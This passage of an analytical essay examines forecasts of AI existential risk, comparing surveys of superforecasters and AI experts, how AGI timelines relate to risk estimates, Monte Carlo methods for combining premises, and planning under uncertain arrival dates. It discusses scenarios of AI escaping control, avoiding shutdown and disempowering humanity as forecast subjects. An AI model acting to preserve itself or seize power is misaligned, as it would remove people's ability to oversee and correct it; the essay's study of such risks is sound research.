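| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
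| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in that time | 60% | 70% |

(These are medians, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%.)

The concerned group expects almost all of the danger to come this century, while the sceptics spread it over many centuries. Slow change may therefore be a large part of what they disagree about, but the evidence is hard to interpret because the horizon and the list of outcomes changed at the same time.

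For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final estimate was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider list of outcomes by the same date, it was less than five times as high, and extending the horizon to a thousand years reduces that to 1.3 times. Most of the fall in the ratio therefore comes from counting milder disasters. In percentage points, however, counting milder disasters widens the gap from 20 to 27, and extending the horizon then narrows it to 10.

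The sceptics gave a 4% chance that people would misuse AI in a way that badly reduced human wellbeing by 2100, twice the concerned group's estimate. The groups disagreed most about whether AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 12% and the sceptics at 0.02%.

The 2022 tournament shows a similar pattern with more people. Hadshar reports the forecasts of extinction caused by AI, which in the tournament included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The last three rows cover only the people who also answered the follow-up survey. They gave their unconditional estimates in the tournament and their estimates assuming AGI (again, cheap AI that can fully replace human labour) in the survey.

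| Extinction risk | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 0.02 |
| By 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 1.1 |
| By 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 | 2.6 |
| By 2100, people in the follow-up | 0.225% | 2% | 9 | 1.8 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 | 5 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 | 4 |

Superforecasters and experts both gave higher estimates of the risk when they assumed AGI by 2070, so the date matters to both groups. But the experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from nine times, and the gap in percentage points grew. Assuming AGI by 2070, superforecasters put the risk by 2100 at 1%, which is half of what the experts gave without assuming any date.

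Adding another century after AGI made much more difference. The superforecasters' estimate tripled, while the experts' rose by only a percentage point. The superforecasters seem to expect any catastrophe long after AGI arrives, while the experts seem to expect it fairly soon after. This disagreement about timing is separate from the usual one about when AGI will be built.

The last three rows cover only 21 to 23 experts, compared with 78 superforecasters. In the follow-up, the question about human extinction also didn't specify AI as the cause. Even so, the same pattern appeared among the 22 participants a year later.

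### People who agree about the date

Another approach is to check whether people with similar timelines agree about the risk. In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers working on existential risk and AI safety gave estimates of both in a survey before a summit they were attending.

Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI, defined as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, was 2033. The middle half of the dates fell between 2031 and 2036, and all of them fell between 2027 and 2045. Their median risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause, was 25%. They disagreed much more about this risk than about the dates, with the middle half of the answers running from 14% to 50% and the full range from 5% to 95%.

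The correlation between date and risk was −0.25, so people who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher risk. A straight-line relationship with dates can account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates (the square of the correlation). In a sample of 59, a correlation of this size could also be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero.

Risk estimates can vary fairly strongly with dates even when the correlation is weak. The risk estimates had a standard deviation of 24 points, and the spread of the dates suggests a standard deviation of about four years. With those figures, a date one year later goes with a risk about 1.5 points lower, so two people whose dates were ten years apart would differ by 15 points on average. The correlation is small partly because few respondents' dates were that far apart. If the dates had been twice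 as spread out, with the same slope and scatter around it, the correlation would have been about −0.46.

The selection of participants probably also weakens the correlation. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 and thinks the risk is 1% is unlikely to work on existential risk or attend a summit about it. The attendees who expected AGI later presumably had some other reason to worry. The sample therefore leaves out people who expect AGI late and see little danger, and their answers would make the correlation stronger.

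There could also be an error in the other direction. Critics of the survey pointed out that the organisers had invited people who largely shared a set of views, and that the summit's reading list promoted some of those views. If people adopt early dates and high risk estimates from the same colleagues and essays, the two will be correlated even if neither causes the other.

So the correlation can't show how much of the disagreement about risk among AI researchers or the public comes from dates, or that expecting AGI early makes people worried. It does count against a simple version of the claim, in which someone's AGI date is enough to predict their estimate of the risk.

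### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, mostly academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a tool that its users will control, and tends to think that warnings of catastrophe are overstated and that anyone could switch off a misbehaving system. The other group sees future AI as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

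Field also uses the word "timelines", but he asked when people *wanted* AGI, not when they expected it. People who think AI is a controllable tool tended to want it sooner, probably because of their views on risk. That preference does not show whether their forecasts differ.

Of the people Field asked, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The next table shows average agreement, from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

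| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Safety researchers and academics disagree about how distant AGI is nearly as much as they disagree about whether people could switch it off. Dates therefore seem to matter more here than they did between the sceptics and the concerned, who all had to work through the arguments in detail. But the survey statement about AGI's distance mixes a forecast with a judgement about what deserves attention, so someone who expects AGI in 2050 could reasonably agree or disagree with it. The safety researchers' figures are also shaky, because their survey averages are all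 multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions.

Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. In his survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to stay switched on and gain resources. Those who knew the term better were less likely to say that the risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, could explain instrumental convergence to the other side, and ended with a risk estimate of 0.12%. This is strong evidence against Field's explanation, at least for people like them.

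### When the dates moved

If expecting AI sooner causes concern, researchers should have become more worried as their forecast dates moved earlier. AI Impacts' surveys allow a rough check, because in each round the researchers estimated both the dates and the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment.

| Survey | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 5% |
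| 2023 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 10% |

Between 2022 and 2023 the date came forward by 13 years, and the median risk stayed at 5%. The following year the date came forward by another five years, and the median risk doubled to 10%. Over the whole period both changed in the direction the claim predicts, but the median risk didn't rise in the year when the date moved most.

The doubling may also reflect a smaller change in opinion than it suggests. People like to answer in round numbers, so the median tends to jump straight from 5% to 10%. Field notes that roughly 40% of respondents to the 2023 survey already gave a catastrophic outcome more than a 10% chance, so the median would have moved to 10% if a tenth of respondents, or fewer, had changed their minds. Wording has had an effect of the same size. When AI Impacts asked specifically about catastrophe from people losing control of AI,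 the median was already 10% in 2022 and 2023, even though this outcome is narrower and so can't be more likely.

AI Impacts also widened its sample, from authors at two machine learning conferences in 2022 to authors at six conferences and journals in 2023, so some of the change in answers could come from who replied. The question also sets no time limit, so people who think the risk is the same whenever advanced AI arrives had little reason to raise their answers when the forecast arrival date moved earlier.

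### The best case for dates

People who think that short timelines drive concern can accept nearly all of this evidence if they change the milestone. They could argue that concern depends on when AI becomes more powerful than humanity. The groups in the 2023 project gave estimates of that date that were four centuries apart.

The sceptics' reasons for their late date were about the pace of AI progress rather than its danger. They expected a long tail of tasks that AI couldn't do, slow progress in robotics, and delays while companies adopted the technology. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared with the concerned group's 4%. One sceptic said he would see the risk very differently if the question were about the 22nd century or later. The sceptics would very likely have put the risk above 0.12% if they had been sure that AI would overtake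 humanity in 2045.

This date already includes a judgement about danger. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would dominate people at least as thoroughly as people dominated other animals in 2023. Someone who expects people to keep AI under control will give a very late date, or say "never", as three of the 11 sceptics did, however soon they expect AI to be able to outthink us. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was also unsure whether the question covered a world in which people willingly defer to AI advisers who act in their interests, or one in which they gradually turn into AI themselves. The gap of 405 years therefore combines disagreement about capability with disagreement about control, and nobody can tell from the answers how large each part is.

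A better question would specify what AI can do but not who is in charge. Forecasters could assume, for example, that by 2045 AI and robots can do every mental and physical task better and more cheaply than people, and that companies use them widely. If the sceptics' estimate then rose to 10%, most of the original disagreement would have been about the pace of AI progress. If it stayed near 1%, as it did when they imagined AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, the disagreement would be about what such machines would do.

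## How uncertain dates make a risk estimate uncertain

A forecaster can be very unsure when highly capable AI will arrive and still give one figure for the risk. If she thinks it could come in 2028 or in 2070, she can average the risk over the possible dates instead of reporting a range such as "between 15% and 50%". Her uncertainty still determines how far her figure would move if she learned the date, and it leaves room for someone with a different timeline to get a different figure from the same risk curve.

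### Two timelines and two curves

This table shows two timelines and two risk curves. The steep curve comes from the Metaculus question on arrival periods, and the flatter one comes from Lifland's 2022 table.

| AI arrives | Timeline A | Timeline B | Risk, steep curve | Risk, flatter curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2020s | 60% | 10% | 50% | 60% |
| 2030s | 25% | 25% | 28% | 55% |
| 2040–2059 | 10% | 35% | 16% | 50% |
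| 2060–2099 | 5% | 20% | 15% | 45% |
| Later or never | 0% | 10% | – | – |

Suppose that only catastrophes before 2100 count, and that any catastrophe follows soon after arrival. Timeline A and the steep curve then give a risk of 30% + 7% + 1.6% + 0.75%, or about 39%. The last column of the table below shows how far each estimate would typically move if the forecaster learned the arrival period.

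| Timeline and curve | Risk before 2100 | Standard deviation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| A, steep | 39% | 14 points |
| B, steep | 21% | 12 points |
| A, flatter | 57% | 4 points |
| B, flatter | 46% | 16 points |

If R is the overall risk, the standard deviation is:

√[p₁(r₁ − R)² + p₂(r₂ − R)² + … + pₙ(rₙ − R)²]

Any chance of "later or never" enters as one more period, with a risk of zero.

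With timeline A and the steep curve, the forecaster has a 60% chance of learning that AI arrives in the late 2020s, which would raise her risk estimate from 39% to 50%. She has a 25% chance of lowering it to 28% and a 15% chance of lowering it to about 16%. The rises and falls cancel out when weighted by their probabilities. Learning the date might not make her any surer of the outcome, because if AI arrives in the late 2020s, she will think catastrophe is as likely as not.

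For timeline B on the flatter curve, more than four fifths of the variance behind the 16 points comes from the 10% chance that AI arrives after 2100 or never, which would take the estimate from 46% to zero. The risk on that curve otherwise hardly depends on the date, so a forecaster with this curve should care more about whether AI arrives this century than about which decade it arrives in.

Moving ten points of probability from 2040–2059 to the late 2020s adds 3.4 points of risk on the steep curve and 1 point on the flatter one. Moving ten points from "later or never" to 2040–2059 adds 1.6 points on the steep curve and 5 on the flatter one. Timelines therefore matter more when r(t) is steeper and when more probability lies beyond the horizon. People need their own estimate of r(t) before they can judge how much to worry about shorter timelines.

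Looking up the risk at the median date, instead of computing the sum, widens the gap between the two forecasters from about 19 points to 34. The median of timeline A falls in the late 2020s, which gives 50% on the steep curve instead of 39%. The median of timeline B falls in 2040–2059, which gives 16% instead of 21%.

Some of that gap will close as time passes. If AI arrives in the late 2020s, both forecasters will put the risk at 50%. If 2030 begins without it, the first will lower her estimate from 39% to 23% and the second from 21% to 17%, which leaves them 6 points apart. The gap narrows this way only because both forecasters use the same curve.

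### Simulating the conditional risk

Most forecasters are at least as unsure about the curve as about the date. They can simulate the risk the way modellers simulate arrival dates, by drawing the uncertain numbers at random many times. Alex Bates, a health economist, did this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund. The foundation had put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if AGI is invented, and offered prizes for arguments that would change its mind.

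Bates adapted Carlsmith's premises by dropping the one about whether anyone can build the AI, since the contest question assumed someone would, and adding one to exclude deliberate misuse. Forty-two readers of websites where people discuss AI risk then gave a probability for each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% |
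| Aligned AI is at first much harder to build than misaligned AI that looks attractive to deploy | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

These averages multiply to 18.7%. In each of the simulation's 5,000 runs, Bates picked one person's answer to each of the six premises at random and multiplied the six answers together. The answers usually came from six different people. He took the method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it to explain why people have seen no sign of aliens. They argued that the average number of civilisations across all plausible assumptions can be large even if there is a good chance that we are alone.

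Just over half of the 5,000 products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and gave 1.6% as his headline figure.

A smaller example shows why most of the products are so low. Suppose a catastrophe requires two things to go wrong, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. The four possible products are 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. Their mean is 25%, but three of the four are 9% or less. A high probability for one premise can't make up for a low probability for another, because the product can't exceed the lowest probability.

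The mean can be below the typical result. If a forecaster draws arrival dates at random from timeline A and looks up each date's risk on the steep curve, 60% of her draws give a risk of 50%, but the mean risk is 39%.

### Which average to report

Bates's survey can produce very different figures for the same risk.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| People's direct estimates of the overall risk, averaged | 23.2% |
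| Average answers to the six premises, multiplied | 18.7% |
| Ordinary mean of the 5,000 products | Just under 10% |
| Each person's own six answers multiplied, then averaged as odds | 2.3% |
| The 5,000 products, averaged as odds | 1.6% |

Bates averaged the odds by taking their geometric mean, which means multiplying them together and then taking a root. Very small numbers affect this mean far more than they affect an ordinary mean. He also averaged the answers to each premise this way, but a few low answers pull that average down less when most of the others are close to 100%.

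The random sampling barely changes the ordinary mean. When the draws are independent, the mean of the products tends towards the product of the means, however widely the answers vary. Multiplying the ordinary means of the six premises gives 9.7% without any simulation. The drop from 9.7% to 1.6% comes from the choice of average at the end.

If the 5,000 products describe worlds we might be living in, the ordinary mean is the right one. About 5% of those worlds have a risk of 50% or more, and they alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the mean, which is more than 1.6%. Bates defended the geometric mean as a reasonable default for combining different people's forecasts, and Samotsvety used it for that purpose. But if we treat the products as different people's forecasts, they no longer imply that we probably live in a low-risk world. Bates didn't hold strongly to the 1.6% and thought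 the whole distribution mattered more than any average.

Bates also thought his respondents were consistent, since their direct estimates averaged 23.2% and their average answers to the six premises multiplied to 18.7%. But multiplying each person's own six answers and then averaging the products gives only 2.3%, a tenth of the average direct estimate. Either many respondents didn't believe the product of their own answers, or they had in mind routes to catastrophe that the six premises leave out.

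A few low answers have a large effect on the result. When Bates removed the most extreme tenth of the answers, apparently all from the low end, the result rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

### Premises that move together

Bates says that his method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". In his example, if the best route to AGI is copying human brains into computers, alignment might be easy as well, because the AI would start with human values. Someone simulating the risk therefore can't sample the route to AGI and the difficulty of alignment independently.

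In the two-premise case, suppose that the probabilities are either both high or both low. The product is then 81% or 1%, and its mean rises from 25% to 41%. The geometric mean of the products is 9% in both versions, so anyone who reports only that average will miss the problem. The error grows with more premises, as it did with the six safeguards in the careless and careful worlds.

Low answers also came from the same people more often than chance would suggest. The survey had 19 answers below 10%. If they had been scattered at random, about 13 people would have given exactly one and about three would have given two or more. Instead, five people gave one and five gave two or more. A simulation that mixes different people's answers therefore creates combinations that few of them would accept, although a correlation between opinions doesn't prove that the premises are linked in reality.

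Bates thinks the objection isn't fatal. He tried a fix but decided that it needed someone with more statistical skill than he had. He also notes that the skew towards low results remains if he merges some of the premises, or replaces the survey with the estimates of Carlsmith and his reviewers. That answers the worry about his survey, but all of these versions still draw the premises independently.

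A single chain of premises leaves out other routes to catastrophe too. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate a probability of extinction and warn against multiplying one universal set of factors, because different factors matter on different routes. For example, people could do severe harm with AI that has little autonomy. In a simulation of one chain, drawing a very low probability for any premise brings the total risk close to zero. If a separate route carries a 5% risk, the total cannot fall below 5%.

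### A probability of a probability

Some readers objected to the idea of being "51% sure that the risk is below 3%" because, in their view, the extra layer of probability adds nothing. If someone gives a 50% chance that the risk is 1% and a 50% chance that it is 99%, her probability of catastrophe is 50%, and she should accept the same bets as someone who simply says 50%.

Bates replied with the example of a house in a neighbourhood where some homes have faulty wiring. The owner thinks she has a 10% chance of a fire each year. She then learns that one bad electrician did all the faulty work, and that his houses have a 50% chance of a fire each year while the others have 1%. Before buying expensive insurance or selling the house, she should find out who wired it. The extra layer of uncertainty is useful because she can use it to decide what to investigate.

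That reply works for houses because she can discover the electrician's identity. It also works for arrival dates. "The risk is 50% if AI arrives in the late 2020s and 16% if it arrives in the 2040s" expresses probabilities about probabilities, and in time everyone will know which figure applies.

It works less well for the survey. One respondent might say 50% because she thinks alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible. Another might say 50% because he expects the outcome to depend on luck no matter how hard alignment is. The simulation treats their answers as identical, although only the first respondent thinks research could reveal whether we are safe. The spread of the 5,000 products therefore mostly measures how much the 42 respondents disagree, and gives little information about how dangerous different possible worlds are.

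Bates included dates in a later model. Half of the people in his survey expected an AI catastrophe, if there was one, by the mid-2050s, while the median date for solving alignment was 2060. A model that used only the medians would always have the solution arrive too late. When he drew both dates from the full range of answers, the solution sometimes came first, and the risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. Part of that fall, however, occurred only because other disasters, such as nuclear war, sometimes came first.

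Uncertainty about dates lowered the average risk in this model because the risk depended on which of two events came first. Moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, so the model's curve is steeper than Lifland's but less steep than Metaculus's. The model assumes that a single breakthrough would completely end the danger from misaligned AI, so it may overstate the benefit of extra time.

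### How far apart the answers are

Survey answers about AI risk differ by much more than these timelines could explain. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and their highest estimate was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero one. Apart from two outliers, the AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty.

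On the steep curve, anyone who is sure that AI will arrive before 2100 will get a risk between 15% and 50%, so differences in their timelines can change the estimate by at most a factor of just over three. A much lower estimate requires a different curve or a very small chance that AI arrives at all.

Uncertainty about when AI will arrive may explain more of the spread in short-run forecasts than in long-run ones. The experts' estimates of extinction by 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude, far more than their estimates for 2100. If one person gave highly capable AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and another gave it 1 in 100,000, their risk estimates would differ by a factor of 20,000 even if they agreed about the danger. If they gave it a 50% and a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, their estimates for that date would differ by less than a factor of two. But superforecasters' estimates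 for nuclear war also varied more for 2030 than for 2100, though to a lesser extent. Nuclear weapons already exist, so uncertain arrival dates can't be the only reason short-run forecasts vary more. People may also be bad at choosing between very small numbers.

The factor of 100 billion also makes the disagreement sound more important than it is. Few decisions, if any, seem likely to depend on whether the risk is one in a million or one in a trillion. The philosopher David Thorstad amazed readers of LessWrong in 2021 when he put the risk by 2070 at 0.00002%, yet his figure would not have been among the lowest tenth of the superforecasters' estimates. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports the range that matters. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the tournament ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of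 the superforecasters put the risk at 1% or below.

With answers this spread out, the average depends heavily on who takes part. If nine people say 0.1% and one says 50%, the mean is 5.1%. Replacing the person who said 50% with someone who says 0.1% cuts the mean to 0.1%. A 2021 survey sampled 44 people working on long-term AI risk, a group less likely to include sceptics, and even its lowest answer was 1.9%, above Bates's headline figure.

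### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, researchers at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on any of these figures. They say there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic and that all three fail here.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases, as insurers do with car accidents. Forecasters have compared AI catastrophe with animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but neither comparison is much evidence of whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate the probability from a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. Cotra's biological anchors are the nearest equivalent for AI, but they leave out loss of control.

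The last way is to trust people who have forecast well before. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a good record doesn't show that someone can judge very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two forecasters differ on just one event in a hundred, and only slightly. Under a common logarithmic scoring rule, their scores differ on average by around 0.0001 per forecast, while luck makes single scores vary by about 0.3. Telling which forecaster was better would take on the order of 100 million forecasts.

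This result covers only part of the dispute about AI. The number of forecasts needed is proportional to 1/f⁴, where f is the lowest figure the cautious forecaster will give, so it falls from 100 million at 1% to about 600 at 20%. Scoring could therefore catch a forecaster who habitually says 20% when the truth is 1%, if there were enough similar events to score. The main obstacle to scoring forecasts of AI catastrophe is that there aren't enough comparable events.

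Some forecasters share part of this doubt. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), written with early input from Samotsvety's Misha Yagudin, says excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the communities that produce these estimates. They also doubt that policymakers know what to do with the numbers. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that term.

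They object less to forecasts of AI milestones, because people can check those and learn who makes them well. Their objection therefore applies much more to r than to p in the risk sum, although they complain that many milestones are poor indicators of AI's real effects. Better timelines would not solve the problem, because even if everyone accepted timeline A, the choice between the steep curve and the flatter one would still move the estimated risk from 39% to 57%.

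In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus at the time, defends putting probabilities on such events. She argues that numerical forecasts of AI progress let people see who is consistently right. That is true, but Narayanan and Kapoor already grant it for milestones, and it does not help anyone check a conditional risk.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave a better answer, which is that uncertainty affects both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. That is also a judgement about the probability of catastrophe, and it has no better support from comparable cases or theory than the estimates they reject.

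A government can't avoid such judgements by refusing to write down a number. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of an AI disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. The rule is worth its cost if that chance is above 0.2%, so a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the chance is lower. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 10% should both support the rule, so the government can decide without knowing which of them is right. If the rule cost $30 billion, it would be worth its cost only if the chance were above 6%, and the decision would depend on which of them is right.

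Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has the burden of proof, since a democratic state should be able to justify its rules to the people they burden. This principle is reasonable for severe restrictions, such as a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify. But it only determines who has to persuade whom, and a risk can be large even if nobody has proved that it is. Narayanan and Kapoor accept policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. The same reader asked whether those policies should also have to work if the risk turns out to be high.

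## Reporting and planning with a wide range of dates

A government that doesn't know whether highly capable AI will arrive in 2028 or 2060 still has to decide what to work on now, and its advisers have to give it a simpler forecast than a full probability distribution. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that most people should plan for every date that informed forecasters find credible, instead of asking whether timelines are short or long.

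He gives two reasons for holding a wide distribution. First, well-informed people disagree by decades. Anyone who settles on a narrow range has to believe that those who disagree with her are very unlikely to see things more clearly than she does, but if they are her equals, they should do so about half the time. Second, many of the experts are unsure themselves. Epoch AI summarised a set of leading forecasts in 2023, and each had at least 50 years between its 10% and 90% dates.

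The argument from disagreement has limits. A forecaster who has spent years on the question needn't treat everyone with an opinion as her equal. She will also count the same views more than once if the people she defers to have already moved their dates towards each other's. Each expert's own uncertainty is harder to dismiss, because even someone who trusted only Kokotajlo would end up with a wide range.

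A newspaper could report Kokotajlo's forecast as 2028, his most likely year, or 2030, his median. Either way, readers would miss the one-in-ten chance that the AI takes more than 25 years to arrive. Ord imagines a smart policymaker who hears the whole distribution and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord thinks this conclusion understates how informative the forecast is, but he prefers it to summarizing the forecast as "4 years".

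Ord also suspects that some disputes about timelines come from people quoting different parts of the same distribution. He agrees both with people worried about extinction, who point out that AI could transform the world within a few years, and with more conservative commentators, who reply that 10 to 20 years is more likely.

Focusing on a single year can also hurt the subject's credibility once that year passes. *AI 2027* was meant to illustrate an early arrival of advanced AI, but many news outlets reported it as a prediction. Ord expects some people to dismiss the whole subject if 2027 is uneventful.

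Toby Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three years to 100 years. A tenth of his probability therefore lies beyond about 2126, outside any risk estimate with a horizon of 2100. His median was still 2038 when Wiblin (2026) interviewed him for *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in July. Ord didn't rule out transformative AI within nine months, but he gave several reasons why AGI could be more than a decade away. Nobody knows how many kinds of ability AI will still have to master after it tops the current benchmarks. Spending on computing power can't keep growing at the same rate. And AI has improved most in areas such as mathematics and coding, where it can practise on problems with checkable answers, whereas learning to run a café profitably in this way would mean running 100,000 unprofitable ones first.

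In the interview he said the best short summary of when AI will arrive is "We don't know", and he warned ministers not to treat this as permission to pick the date they like. If some experts expect a volcano to erupt within a year and others say ten years or more, the nearby town needs an evacuation plan now. It should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, even though they wouldn't be ready in time for an early eruption.

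### The 10% date

In January 2026, Colbourn proposed that headlines report the year by which the chance of AGI reaches 10%, and that this year be the deadline for a global treaty banning superintelligence. A government that instead aims to be ready by the median date accepts an even chance of being too late, which seems reckless if everyone's life is at stake. In the forecast Colbourn used, the 10% year was 2026, though he acknowledged that it would be 2027 in others. He says people would do far more about a 10% chance of aliens landing this year than they are doing about AI.

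The dates by which three forecasters see a 10% chance of advanced AI are much closer together than their median dates. The forecasters define advanced AI somewhat differently, and Cotra has moved her dates earlier since 2020.

| Forecaster | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | 2027 | 2030 | After 2050 |
| Ord, 2026 | 2029 | 2038 | About 2126 |
| Cotra, 2020 | 2031 | About 2050 | After 2100 |

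The medians span 20 years, but the 10% dates span only four. That supports Colbourn's case, because people who disagree about the median may still agree that the danger could come soon. But a headline with only the 10% date would leave out most of their disagreement, and it would make Ord's problem with passing years worse. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 thinks there is a 90% chance that the year will end without it. If it does, people who took 2026 as her prediction will think she was wrong.

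The choice of 10% is also arbitrary. How early to be ready depends on the cost of preparing sooner compared with the cost of being late. Suppose that preparing a safeguard a year sooner costs $1 billion, and that being caught without it costs $20 billion. Preparing sooner is worth the money if AI has more than a 5% chance of arriving in that year. Kokotajlo's figures average about 9% a year up to January 2033, so on his timeline the government should hurry. Ord gives about a one-in-five chance over five years, or 4% a year, so on his timeline hurrying is just short of worthwhile. If being late cost $100 billion, the government should hurry on either timeline.

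The main objection to Colbourn's headline is about which event the forecasters were dating. fergusq's complaint about Metaculus's "weakly general AI" applies to its harder question too. That question asks for a tougher Turing test, the assembly of a model car from instructions, programming challenges and multiple-choice answers, but passing these tests would not show that a system could do AI research or threaten anyone. fergusq suggested forecasting automated AI research directly, since Colbourn's argument depends on it. Colbourn accepted that a company could train a system specifically for the tests, but said nobody seemed to be doing so. He agreed that the most relevant test would be whether a system could match top company staff at AI research, but worried that the world might have passed the point of no return by the time anyone could confirm it.

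Even with a better definition, a timeline forecast covers only when the AI will arrive, so the danger needs a separate estimate. Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, put the chance of AGI in 2026 and the chance of doom given AGI at no more than 10% each, which makes the risk from AGI arriving in 2026 at most 1%. Colbourn thinks AGI would quickly lead to a superintelligence nobody can control, so for him the chance of doom is nearly the same as the chance of AGI. Anyone who publishes a date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving should therefore also give their definition of AGI and the chance of doom if it arrives.

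### Weighting the dates

A planner who accepts a wide range of dates can't prepare equally for all of them. The value of preparing for a period is the probability that AI arrives then, times the risk if it does, times the share of that risk the work would remove. For example, a funder could pay for either a quick project, such as better security at today's AI companies, or a slow one, such as a new research institute.

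| AI arrives | Probability | Risk if it arrives then | Share removed by quick project | Share removed by slow project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 20% | 40% | 2% | 0% |
| 2030s | 40% | 25% | 1% | 2% |
| 2040 or later | 40% | 15% | 0% | 4% |

For arrivals before 2030, the quick project removes 20% × 40% × 2%, or 0.16 percentage points of risk. Over all the periods, it removes 0.26 points and the slow project removes 0.44, so the funder should choose the slow one, even though the early period is the most dangerous. If she changes the timeline probabilities to 50%, 40% and 10%, the quick project removes 0.5 points and the slow one 0.26, so she should choose the quick one instead.

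tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, applies similar reasoning to a career. A student can spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy or start work at once. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more useful, until its effects end after 2036. If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033 and only work before then counted, the options would tie, because five years at 1.4 times the impact equal seven years without the degree.

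But some of the most important decisions, including how to use AI, may come after it arrives. Using rough figures from Greenblatt, tlevin places 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. A student who starts work at once works through all the years before 2037, which hold 60% of the importance. One who takes the degree first misses the years before 2029, which leaves 45%. At 1.4 times the impact, that counts as 63%, so the degree comes out slightly ahead.

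Then tlevin adjusts for how much one person's work can achieve in each period, counting work before 2029 three times as much as work in 2029–2036, and work after 2036 a third as much. The four shares become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. With this adjustment, starting immediately scores 87% and the degree scores 61%.

tlevin warns that these multipliers may be totally wrong, since they come from an internal survey in 2024 that asked a slightly different question. The conclusion doesn't need them to be that large, though. The degree loses whenever work before 2029 counts for more than 1.2 times as much as work in the following eight years. It is more sensitive to the share of importance in the early period. If that share were 5% instead of 15%, and the shares for 2029–2036 stayed the same, early work would have to count for more than 3.6 times as much.

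### Early dates or late ones

The usual argument for planning around early dates is that few people are preparing for them. If AI takes until 2040, governments and many other researchers will be working on the problem by then, and one more person will make less difference. People who plan for an early arrival can also make more specific plans, because they probably know which companies will build the AI, roughly how it will work and who will be in power. And if risk is higher the earlier AI arrives, an early arrival leaves more of it to remove.

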